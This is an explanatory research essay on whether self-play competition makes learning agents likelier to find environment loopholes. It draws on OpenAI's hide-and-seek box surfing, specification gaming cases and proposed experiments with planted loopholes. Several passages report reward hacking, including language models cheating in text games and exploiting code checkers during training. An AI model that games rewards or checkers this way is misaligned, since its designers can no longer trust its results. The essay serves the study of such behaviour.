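# Does competition between learning agents make them more likely to find loopholes in their environment?

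## Self-play, autocurricula and environment loopholes

Self-play trains artificial agents against copies of themselves, or against other agents that are learning at the same time. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI used it to train simulated hiders and seekers to play hide-and-seek in a small virtual arena with boxes and ramps. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues reported in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) that, late in training, the seekers began climbing onto boxes and riding them to the hiders' shelters, a trick the researchers named box surfing. "We were definitely surprised by things like that," Baker said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

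Box surfing works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulation applies that force whether or not the agent is on the ground. A seeker can therefore stand on a box, grip it and move forward, taking the box along. A person on a crate can't do this because the pull of their hands on the crate and the push of their feet against it cancel out.

The agents may have found the flaw because they were competing, or any agent might have found it after that much training. On the first view, competition leads agents to loopholes, meaning ways to score well that the designers never intended, because each side needs a new strategy whenever the other learns to defeat its current one. If this continues long enough, the agents reach parts of the environment that nobody has checked. Baker and colleagues lean toward this view about strategies in general, attributing everything the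 agents invented solely to the competition.

The other answer is that strong optimization is enough for agents to find loopholes. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argued that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution that a poorer algorithm would miss. Their argument does not depend on competition. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including the hide-and-seek case and cases in which an agent with no learning rival exploited its environment just as freely. They conclude that the more capable an optimizer becomes, the less its designers can rely on the usual constraints.

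The disagreement is over whether agents would still find the loopholes if they trained for just as long without learning rivals. The two answers can overlap, because competition may simply be a good way to produce a strong optimizer. The question also applies beyond games, since self-play is now used to train language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) surveys systems in which one copy of a model sets problems and another copy learns to solve them.

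### Learning from reward

The hide-and-seek agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each time step, an agent receives an observation of its environment (for a hider, roughly where the visible boxes and players are), takes an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. An episode is one complete play of the task, from start to reset.

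Training means playing a great many episodes and adjusting the network so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. The quantity to maximize is the average, over episodes, of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number below 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. The designer's wishes affect the policy only through this sum and through the world in which the agent collects it. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose reward goes up as visible clutter goes down. Its owner wants a tidy house, but the robot can earn the same reward by pushing things under the table.

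### Why a simulator is only approximately right

Box surfing appeared after hundreds of millions of episodes, far more than anyone could run with real robots. Researchers therefore train such agents in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. OpenAI used the MuJoCo simulator.

No simulator is exact, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend. They often reduce the contact between two surfaces to a few points. They advance time in discrete steps, and smaller steps give more accurate physics but take more computation. Contact is especially hard to simulate. According to the *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, the standard way of modelling contact with friction leads to NP-hard problems, meaning that no known method solves every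 case quickly. MuJoCo uses a softer model that is easier to compute but lets bodies sink into each other a little. The documentation describes both models as "different approximations to physical reality".

A simulator's errors are too small to notice for most purposes, but a learning agent tries an enormous number of things and keeps whatever earns reward. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. Dharna and colleagues recount an example from hide-and-seek, in which hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

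Box surfing has a different cause, the movement rule. By Baker and colleagues' account, the simulator worked as its users had specified, and a more accurate model of contact would have left the rule in place. Dharna and colleagues, however, call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator.

### Opponents that learn

A two-player game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs always add up to zero. If J(π, μ) is the average score of policy π against an opponent who follows policy μ, then the opponent's average score is −J(π, μ). Against a fixed opponent, training is a search for the π that makes J largest, called the best response to μ. If the opponent is also learning, μ changes during training, and the best response may change with it. A policy that used to score well can therefore become mediocre even though it hasn't changed.

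*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Many researchers also use the term when two separate agents learn side by side. Gerald Tesauro of IBM used self-play to train a backgammon program in the 1990s, and the method later produced some of the strongest programs for Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Much of its appeal is that the agent always has an opponent of about the right strength. In hide-and-seek, a single network controlled every player on both teams, and each player acted on its own observations. Separate networks went through the same stages of strategy but needed more episodes.

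*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one training routine, in which one side keeps its policy fixed while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. An agent trained this way can overfit to its latest opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, so developers often draw opponents from a pool that includes old versions.

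### Autocurricula

An agent that has mastered its environment has nothing left to learn from it. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone alone at a Go board, a 19-by-19 grid, who places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The player learns by trial and error to line the edge of the board, which is the best solution. Researchers could then keep supplying new puzzles, but designing good tasks by hand is slow. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem".

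Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns the puzzle into the game of Go. The white stones get in the way of black's territory, and the edge of the board no longer determines the result. People have studied Go for millennia, and neither they nor programs have exhausted it. Volunteers are still training KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, continuing from where an earlier run stopped in June 2020. The volunteers' run has produced more than 59 million training games by the project's own count, and the project added another very strong network in April 2026.

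Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well a policy does compared with the other policies the agent could follow. A curriculum is a sequence of challenges, which in machine learning is usually arranged by a researcher. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another, because each agent's adaptation changes the situation to which the others have to adapt. Cooperation can generate an autocurriculum, for instance when a group has to stop its own members from overusing a shared resource. A competitive autocurriculum is an arms race, a term evolutionary biologists already used for competition between species.

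Some newer work uses "autocurriculum" more loosely. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), an AI model watches videos of the agents and recommends their next task. Because the challenges come from this teacher model, a loophole found in such training would provide little evidence about the effect of competition.

Leibo and colleagues' second idea is exploration by exploitation, in which an agent with adapting rivals can reach new situations simply by pursuing reward. When its rivals change, its old policy stops working, and the same pursuit of reward leads it somewhere new. In the usual account of reinforcement learning, an agent must choose between exploiting its best policy and giving up some reward to try something else.

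While the hiders stay in the open, a seeker that is good at chasing scores about the same whether or not it uses ramps, so training does little to favor using them. Once the hiders shut themselves in behind boxes, only a seeker that uses ramps can reach them. In the notation above, J was nearly the same for the two policies until the change in μ made it higher for the one that uses ramps. A rival's change can therefore increase the reward for a discovery, but the agent still has to make that discovery through randomness in its own actions before training can reinforce it.

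An arms race also may not produce new strategies. Leibo and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy loses to another, so the players can cycle through the same strategies forever. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes the process as limited, even in theory, by the agents' capacity to learn and the range of strategies the environment allows. That range can be wider than the designers think. Box surfing was possible in OpenAI's environment from the first episode, and OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies the agents found.

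### The rules of the game

Each episode of hide-and-seek has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. They play among randomly generated rooms and walls, with three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. It sees other players and objects only if they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it.

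An episode lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96 (40 per cent), the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to run away or build. After that, every hider gets +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so using one increases their reward only if it helps them hide or seek.

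An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square also gets a reward of −10, so the game is not quite zero-sum, though the rewards for hiding and seeking are. According to Dharna and colleagues, the arena had no edge in early versions, and the hiders learned to pick up a piece of wall and run away behind it forever, which won them every game. In response, the researchers walled in the arena and added the penalty.

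### Specification gaming and environment loopholes

Krakovna and colleagues use the term specification gaming for behaviour that literally satisfies an objective without achieving what the designer wanted. In their example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. The fault there lay in the reward, but they also count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so exploiting a simulator bug is specification gaming too. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment. An environment loophole is a way to score well that the rules or the simulator permit but the designers did not intend. It differs from an opponent weakness, which is a flaw in what a rival has learned. If a hider always runs to the same corner, a seeker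 can exploit the habit only until the hider drops it, whereas a flaw in the movement rule remains available to later players. By this standard, the reward in hide-and-seek worked as planned even during box surfing, because the seekers earned their points by finding hiders, though they used a loophole to reach them.

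## What "more likely" means and how it could be measured

To compare two ways of training, researchers need to count the loopholes that agents find under each. But the word "exploit" can mean using a flaw in the environment, a flaw in the reward or a weakness in an opponent. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the third kind, in which trained agents found six ways to beat the goalie in a development version of the hockey game NHL 26. Researchers can tell the three kinds apart by asking whether someone would have to fix the environment, the reward or the opponent to stop the exploit.

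### Sorting the hard cases

By this test, box surfing is a flaw in the environment, because ending it would mean changing the movement rule, whether or not that rule counts as a simulator bug. The hiders learned to counter box surfing by locking every box before building their shelter, but this didn't change the movement rule. Baker and colleagues report that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned this defence, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

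The case of the hiders who ran away behind a piece of wall is harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues list it under environment weaknesses but say it could easily have gone under flawed objectives, since the researchers changed both the arena and the reward.

A behaviour can appear late and be difficult and clever without being a loophole. Seekers took about 100 million episodes to start using ramps, but the environment doesn't need fixing to prevent this. Baker and colleagues included the ramps in their design and at first expected the hiders' defence against them to be the last strategy to appear.

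The most awkward case is a variant that Baker and colleagues call the food protection game. Three hiders guard 50 food pellets scattered over the middle of a walled arena, and two seekers try to collect them. Each pellet collected gives the seekers +3 and the hiders −3. An episode lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move for the first 100, and they must stand still for the last 60. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, after about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the first phase and wall them in with long boxes.

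The trick fits the definition of an environment loophole because it exploits a rule that freezes the seekers without protecting them. The physics worked correctly, and the reward measured what the designers cared about, which was food kept from the seekers. More training could not have helped the seekers, because they could not move while the hiders were pushing them. However, Baker and colleagues, who call the behaviour "completely surprising", present it as evidence that competition can produce complex behaviour. They tried several versions of a penalty for hiders who came too close to the wall, and the hiders trapped the seekers every time.

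The trap is a loophole if the term covers anything the designers failed to foresee, but it might not be if the term covers only what they would want to fix. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting loopholes themselves and listing them before training starts.

### Four readings of "more likely"

Even with an agreed list, "more likely" can mean that agents find a loophole in a larger share of training runs, make more discoveries per episode or per unit of computation, or make more discoveries than other agents of equal skill. In the invented example below, researchers carry out 20 self-play runs of 400 million episodes each, and 20 runs of 100 million episodes each in which a lone agent earns reward for novelty. An episode takes three times as much computation in the novelty runs because a second network must estimate how new each situation is.

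| Measure | Self-play | Novelty reward | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that find the loophole | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Self-play |
| Discoveries per billion episodes | 1.5 | 3 | Novelty reward |
| Discoveries per unit of computation (one unit = a billion self-play episodes) | 1.5 | 1 | Self-play |
| Runs that have found it on first reaching a set level of skill | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Neither |

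The self-play runs have the advantage of lasting four times as long. Suppose a novelty run has a 30 per cent chance of finding the loophole in any 100 million episodes. A run of 400 million would then have a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, which is higher than the 60 per cent for self-play. But this assumes that the chance stays constant, and it probably won't. In hide-and-seek, for example, box surfing helped the seekers little until the hiders had built shelters and locked the ramps away. Researchers would have to extend the novelty runs to 400 million episodes to find out.

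Different measures can also rank the same networks differently in real training. Baker and colleagues compared their network, which used self-attention to relate objects to one another, with a simpler network that had a similar number of parameters. The self-attention network needed fewer episodes to reach the ramp defence stage but took slightly more time.

Researchers also have to decide when an agent has found a loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted cheats in text games and counted a series of games as hacked if a language model used a cheat even once. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied language models learning to write code and dated the onset of exploitation to the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited a loophole. These two standards would rank a training method differently if it often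 led agents to stumble on a loophole but seldom led them to rely on it.

Equal skill is the hardest condition to establish, because an agent's results depend on whom it plays. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained only against a baseline program beat that program by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, but lost to an agent trained through self-play by 14.3 to 0.7.

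Roth and colleagues offer a partial solution, the hack-free win rate, which is the share of games a model wins among those in which it does not cheat. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-Codex had almost the same rate, 52.3 and 52.6 per cent, but GPT-5-Codex cheated in 23.3 per cent of its series of games and GPT-5.4 in 8.5 per cent. So models of similar skill can differ greatly in how often they exploit a flaw. The measure may overstate the skill of a model that cheats mainly when it is losing, because the games left in the count are easier. Testing every agent in a copy of the environment with the loophole closed would be cleaner.

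### What to compare self-play with

The simplest comparison is with a lone agent that has a fixed goal, such as a seeker that has to reach a target inside a sealed shelter, in the same arena with the same boxes. If this agent finds the loophole less often than a self-play agent, competition may be the reason, but the two tasks also differ in how hard they are and how much they vary.

Training against a fixed opponent keeps the game the same and removes only the opponent's learning. But the agent may soon have nothing left to learn. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a proposer sets search tasks for a solver, and both normally learn. When only the solver learned, its reward quickly levelled off near 0.9.

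A reward for novelty keeps an agent exploring without an opponent, but the agent may find a shortcut in that reward too. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the video game Pokémon Red that earned a reward for each new screen and ended up staying near some animated flowers and water. Baker and colleagues trained novelty-seeking agents in their arena, but they compared how much the agents and boxes moved and did not count loopholes.

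The choice of opponents within self-play also matters. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training methods for a card game on a limited budget. Agents that played only against their current selves did slightly better than agents that played against earlier saved versions of themselves. Researchers running an experiment on loopholes would have to report the opponent pool, because the effect of changing the pool could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of competition.

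### An experiment that would decide the matter

Game testers already plant flaws for learning agents to find. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment in which a missing collision mesh, the invisible surface that makes an object solid, opens a shortcut to the goal. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022) planted two simulated performance bugs in CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a cart. Agents that had learned only to play the game ran into at least one bug in a median of 706 episodes out of 1,000, although the bugs gave them no reward. A count of loopholes should therefore record whether an agent benefits from a flaw, since it can run into one by accident.

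The planted loopholes should range from easy to hard. Roth and colleagues built six levels of concealment for their single-player games. At the easiest level, the model's instructions state where the answer is, and at the hardest, the answer is encrypted in a crowded file system. But difficulty depends on more than how well a loophole is hidden. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracks 14 known ways to fool a checker, the program or model that decides whether an answer earns reward. In 5 of its 12 main training runs, the trick that became dominant was neither the one the checker wrongly accepted most often nor the one the model was most prone to produce. The model exploited the checker only on hard problems, where a successful trick gave about 2.6 times the training advantage it gave on easy ones.

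Roth and colleagues likewise found that most models cheated more as the games got harder. This matters for self-play because an improving opponent makes the intended route harder. A rise in loophole use might then come from the difficulty alone, and an equally strong opponent that had stopped learning would produce it too. Four conditions would separate these possibilities:

- In live self-play, both sides learn throughout.
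- Against a fixed final opponent, the agent trains from scratch against a frozen policy from the end of a live run.
- With replayed opponents, the agent meets the successive policies recorded in someone else's live run, in their original order, and they do not respond to anything it does.
- With a single-agent goal, the agent works in the same environment, with the same loopholes and no rival.

The recorded opponents could spoil the test if they had already learned to block the loophole. The last hiders in OpenAI's experiment locked all the boxes, so a new seeker training against them would have had little chance to discover box surfing. Researchers could plant loopholes that no opponent can block, or use only opponents recorded before the loophole was first used in the live run. They should also give each side its own network, because a single network controlling both sides would get more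 experience from the same number of episodes than an agent in the other conditions.

The experiment would need many runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in training. Deng and colleagues made 325 runs on coding tasks with planted loopholes and no opponent, and the onset of exploitation varied even between runs with identical settings. When they used five runs to estimate the median onset in other runs of the same kind, the estimate was off by about 24 per cent. Task order had a larger effect. Four orders picked to delay exploitation postponed its onset by 96.6 per cent on average, compared with four ordinary orders. Self-play also changes the order in which an agent meets easy and hard situations, so even a twofold difference in onset between self-play and a lone agent would not show that competition was the cause.

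If the true discovery rates were 60 and 30 per cent, as in the invented example, an experiment would need about 42 runs per condition, by a standard calculation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Baker and colleagues based their main hide-and-seek result on three runs.

If agents in all four conditions found the loopholes about equally often, competition would add nothing to the effect of training. If the fixed opponent matched live self-play and the lone agent found fewer loopholes, the cause would be a strong opponent, whether or not it was still learning. If the replay matched live self-play but the fixed opponent did not, that would point to the changing sequence of challenges, which a designer could supply without any rivalry. The agents' responses to one another would matter in their own right only if live self-play led to more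 loopholes than the replay. The lone agent could also find the most, perhaps because self-play agents had spent their training adapting to each other's habits.

If self-play agents are more likely to find loopholes, the difference might disappear when they are compared with equally skilled agents trained another way. Competition would then still have caused the discoveries, but by making the agents stronger, and another method that made agents equally strong should carry the same risk.

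### Partial versions of the experiment

No published study appears to have combined planted loopholes with all four conditions. Roth and colleagues planted loopholes in both one-player and two-player games, but they tested models that had already finished training, and the loopholes differed between the two kinds of game.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, varied the opponents in Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A language model wrote and revised the programs. The programs it developed to beat a single human-written opponent beat or tied, on average, only 27.9 per cent of 294 human-written programs. When each new program had to beat earlier winners, success against unfamiliar human-written programs rose from round to round across 96 runs. But later programs also came after more rounds of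 search, so the comparison does not separate the effect of changing opponents from that of longer training. It also measures general strength and does not count loopholes.

The closest precedent is a study from evolutionary biology, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014). It used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A host program obtains resources by performing any of nine logic functions. A parasite can infect a host if both perform the same function, and it then takes 80 per cent of the host's processing time. The difficulty of each function is known in advance because it is defined as the smallest number of basic logic operations that can produce the function.

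The hardest function evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with live parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Zaman and colleagues then tested two treatments in which the parasites could not respond to the hosts. In one, they froze the mix of parasites from halfway through a live run. In the other, they replayed the recorded changes in that mix. Both treatments produced hosts that were more complex than those that evolved without parasites, but much less complex than those that coevolved with live ones. When the researchers instead had the two sides take turns, keeping only one resistant host and then one parasite able to infect it at each step, the hosts ended up no more complex than hosts that had evolved alone.

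We would expect this pattern if mutual adaptation matters in itself, but the replay result is weaker than it looks. The parasites died out in 30 of the replay populations, against 12 of the live ones, and hosts without parasites were no longer under pressure to change. The experimenters had also built the functions into the system as intended routes, so the result is about finding difficult behaviour in general, not loopholes in particular. In an earlier Avida study that Zaman and colleagues cite, 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest function without parasites when the experimenters rewarded the simpler functions that lead up to it.

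## The argument that an arms race searches for loopholes

Baker and colleagues and Leibo and colleagues explain how competition leads agents to new strategies. Neither group set out to explain loopholes, but their reasoning extends to them. Written out in full, the extended argument has four premises:

1. In a zero-sum game there is always more reward to win, so the pressure to improve never ends.
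2. Counterstrategies close the intended routes to reward, which makes a loophole more valuable by comparison.
3. Each counterstrategy puts agents in situations that they would not otherwise have reached.
4. A rival has no defence against a loophole it has never met.

If all four premises are true, agents in a long arms race should find loopholes that agents without rivals would miss. A premise does not support this conclusion if it is false of many arms races, or if it is equally true of agents that train without a learning rival.

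### Premise 1: the pressure to improve never ends

The solitary Go player runs out of things to learn. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about any reinforcement learning agent in a small, unchanging world.

Competition changes this, because an agent's opponent improves too, so getting better never uses up the available reward. In a symmetric zero-sum game, for example, both players have the same options, so a policy π that plays an exact copy of itself scores zero on average, however skilled it is. This is written J(π, π) = 0, where J is the first policy's average score against the second. If another policy π′ can beat π, then J(π′, π) is greater than zero and the agent can gain by switching to π′.

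The pressure can end, however, at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Training then has no improvement to reinforce. Leibo and colleagues expect self-play to approach an equilibrium in games with few strategies, although in Go and chess it seems to keep producing new strategies. The premise therefore holds only while at least one side can find a better reply to the other.

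A more serious problem is that many single-agent goals also have no upper limit. A simulated robot rewarded for speed can always earn more by going faster. Once it has run out of legitimate ways to speed up, it may do so by exploiting an error in the simulated physics.

One reply is that a lone agent often gets stuck well short of the limit. For instance, it may settle on a way of running that any small change would make worse. A rival's new strategy can dislodge the agent by making its old behavior stop working. *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ* offers some support for this. It compares a virus grown with evolving bacteria to the same virus grown without host coevolution. Without coevolution, the virus's genetic change seemed to slow after the 94th generation. The coevolving virus kept changing throughout the experiment, 3.4 times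 as fast.

But a virus can change quickly without reaching anything new. Even on the reply's account, an open-ended goal also keeps pressure on the agent, at least until it gets stuck. Premise 1 therefore distinguishes self-play much more clearly from tasks an agent can finish, such as stacking blocks, than from open-ended tasks, such as running.

### Premise 2: closing a route makes a loophole worth more

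The following example uses invented numbers. A seeker gets +1 for winning a game of hide-and-seek and −1 for losing, so if it wins a fraction w of its games, its expected reward is 2w − 1. It can get into the hiders' shelter by using a ramp or surfing on a box.

| | Ramp use | Surfing | Gain from switching to surfing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramps free | 80% wins, reward +0.60 | 80% wins, reward +0.60 | 0 |
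| Ramps locked away | 5% wins, reward −0.90 | 60% wins, reward +0.20 | 1.10 |

While the ramps are free, a seeker that already uses them gains nothing by learning to surf. Once the hiders lock the ramps away, switching to surfing raises its expected reward from −0.90 to +0.20. Surfing now wins 60 per cent of games instead of 80, so it is worth learning only because the seeker's old strategy has become much less effective.

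The effect on training depends on how often the seeker already surfs. Suppose it surfs in a fraction p of its games and uses ramps in the rest, and suppose a single adjustable number in its network controls p in the usual way. If surfing earns s and ramp use earns r, then the push that training gives this number is proportional to

p(1 − p)(s − r).

While the ramps are free, s − r is zero, so there is no push toward surfing. When the hiders lock the ramps away, s − r rises to 1.10. But the whole expression is still only about 0.0011 if the seeker surfs in one game in a thousand, and zero if it never surfs.

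The obvious objection is that the seeker would face the same payoffs if a frozen policy, or the designer, had locked the ramps. (Removing them might have prevented surfing altogether, because OpenAI's seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto the box.)

An experiment by Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, doesn't answer this objection. An attacker sent units down a board towards four defenders, and both sides learned. After 500 episodes, the attacker was hiding a damaging unit behind a sturdy one in 98.2 per cent of episodes and attacking on both flanks in 94 per cent. An attacker trained against defenders that acted at random used these tactics in only 21.2 and 13.7 per cent. Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produced the tactics. But random defenders don't close any routes, and the attacker beat them in an average of 14 steps without clever tactics. The experiment shows that an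 agent learns little from a weak fixed opponent, but leaves open how much it would learn from a strong one.

A better answer to the objection is that a strong fixed opponent closes too many routes too early. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that a beginner who trained against a grandmaster would never win and so would get no reward to learn from. In the formula above, a seeker that loses whatever it does has s = r = −1, so the push is zero again.

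Biologists have tested something close to this. The virus λ infects the bacterium *E. coli* through a surface protein called LamB. The bacteria can become resistant by making much less LamB, which largely blocks the virus's usual route. Four mutations can let the virus enter through a different protein, OmpF. In *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (2022), Gupta, Zaman and colleagues started 12 populations with ordinary bacteria and 12 with bacteria that were already resistant. The virus evolved the ability to use OmpF in 3 of the 12 populations that started with ordinary bacteria and in none of those that started with resistant ones.

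Gupta and colleagues also reconstructed how the virus had evolved to use OmpF in one earlier population. The first mutation helped the virus only against ordinary bacteria, and the next step helped only against resistant ones. Of 24 populations started with viruses one or two mutations short of the new route, 16 completed it against resistant bacteria. Closing the old route therefore helped viruses that already had most of the mutations they needed, but held back those that had fewer.

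The difference between 3 and 0 successes in 12 could easily be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues instead compare the zero with the success rate of about one in four from earlier work, at which 12 failures in a row would happen about 3 per cent of the time. The resistant bacteria could also continue to evolve, so they were an opponent with a head start rather than a fixed one. *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* (Burmeister, Lenski and Meyer, 2016) provides some earlier support, from six viruses evolving towards the new route. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary of the measurements, host resistance increased the relative fitness of four, reduced that of one and made no difference to the other.

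The order of challenges therefore seems to matter, but a designer can arrange an order without any rivalry. Gupta and colleagues did this in computer simulations, in which they switched the virus from ordinary to resistant bacteria on a fixed schedule and the bacteria did not respond to the virus. Under all nine schedules they tried, the virus reached the new route more often than it did with either kind of bacteria alone, and the difference was statistically significant for seven.

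The designer of a hide-and-seek arena could likewise leave the ramps free for the first 100 million episodes and then lock them, but it is hard to know when to do this. Hiders that are learning lock the ramps once seekers have begun to use them, so the timing fits the seekers' progress without anyone planning it. This is an advantage of competition, but a narrower one than premise 2 suggests.

### Premise 3: counterstrategies lead to new situations

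In OpenAI's experiment, the hiders' defence created the arrangement of objects that the seekers' loophole needed. The hiders put a row of locked ramps at the edge of the arena, and the seekers then brought boxes to them. A seeker alone in the arena would seldom come across such a row.

The new situations don't have to be harder ones. In their experiments on digital organisms, Zaman and colleagues also tried starting hosts with the most complex function instead of the usual simple one. When parasites were present, the hosts' complexity fell rapidly at first, because they could escape infection by switching to simpler functions. It levelled off only when they had exhausted the easy options, though it remained higher than in populations without parasites. If learning agents behave similarly, an arms race would first lead them to whatever is undefended and easy to reach, and to a difficult loophole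 only after their rivals had closed the easier routes.

The rivals also have to keep those routes closed. Zaman and colleagues' parasites often performed four or five functions, so they could still infect kinds of host that had become rare. Without this ability, which the researchers call a memory of earlier hosts, a host could have escaped by returning to a function it had abandoned long before.

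#### Cycling and forgetting

Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* how predators and prey can fall into a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the predators use strategy A, which works against prey that use strategy B. The prey switch to C, which defeats A, and the predators switch to D, which defeats C. If B defeats D, the prey go back to B, and the predators then go back to A. Each change helps against the current opponent, but after four changes both sides are using their original strategies again.

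Simione and Nolfi compared methods of evolving simulated predator and prey robots, running each method five times for 150,000 generations. Under ordinary coevolution, they found no evidence of lasting progress. Late robots did no better against opponents from the distant past than against recent ones, and their behaviour did not become more complex. Another method evolved robots against ten opponents at a time, tested them against all 80 opponents, and discarded those that had improved only against the ten. With this filter, predators kept improving against the final generation of prey until about generation 80,000, and prey kept improving against the final predators until about generation 120,000. Both methods used evolving rivals, so competition alone does not explain the progress.

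Leibo and colleagues warn that forgetting can also cause cycles, because an old strategy may return once newer policies can no longer beat it. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies to wrestle, race and take penalty kicks. After very long training, they saw agents overfit to their particular opponents, and win rates could swing back and forth as each side adjusted to the other.

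Keeping old opponents in training can help. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles among Core War programs, meaning sets of three in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. The number of cycles fell by 77 per cent when each new program had to beat up to ten predecessors instead of only the latest. But Simione and Nolfi cite an earlier experiment in which robots that evolved against a complete archive of past opponents ended up less effective than robots that evolved without it.

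Cycling is hard to detect from win rates, which can stay level whether both sides improve or neither does. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) uses a stricter test, the dominance tournament, in which a new strategy counts as progress only if it beats every earlier strategy that counted as progress. This is a good test of general strength but a poor test for loopholes, because an exploit that beats every current opponent would not count if it lost to even one of those earlier strategies.

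Cycling weakens premise 3 without refuting it. An agent that has gone round a cycle many times has had many chances to find a loophole. Leibo and colleagues note that the details of its behaviour may also differ each time, even if the underlying challenge is the same. If each trip round the cycle gave the agent a 2 per cent chance of finding a loophole (again an invented number), its chance of finding one at least once in 50 trips would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A lone agent that has settled on one behaviour may get no such chances. However, the cycling agent may forget the loophole on the next trip, and some loopholes may lie in situations that the cycle never includes.

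#### Stalled arms races

An arms race can also stop. Simione and Nolfi quote the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who listed several possible outcomes besides an endless cycle. One side may drive the other to extinction, one side may reach its optimum and keep the other from reaching its own, or both may settle into a local optimum.

Bansal and colleagues trained four-legged agents to race each other. When each agent trained against only the latest version of its opponent, one became much better early in training and the other never recovered. Using random old versions as opponents made training more stable.

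Viruses and bacteria often end up in a similar position. Dennehy (2012) reviews laboratory experiments in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* and reports that the bacteria frequently win outright. They can become resistant by losing or altering the protein through which the virus enters, whereas the virus has to gain a new ability, which probably takes a rarer mutation. Dennehy cites one estimate that a suitable mutant virus would take more than seven years to appear in a small laboratory vessel. Other pairs keep adapting, and one virus and its host went through at least four rounds in six months. In other experiments an arms race turned into cycling, apparently because resisting, or infecting, ever more kinds of opponent reduced fitness too much.

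#### Whether innovations build on one another

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make the most general case against relying on arms races. They argue that multi-agent methods "still fail at compounding innovation", a process in which each new behaviour produces experience that leads to further new behaviour, as has happened with human technology. As players of a two-player zero-sum game become more skilled, the policies worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, and the agents stop having new experiences. They propose adding social relationships, learning from others and larger groups that coordinate their members.

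Kumar and colleagues' more recent results are consistent with part of this account. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the evolved programs became more alike in how they performed against human-written opponents, and their behaviour changed less from round to round. The method itself caused some of this slowdown, because each new opponent made up a smaller share of a growing set. The researchers had not expected the runs to resemble one another, but the tendency was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs, and the programs' code did not converge.

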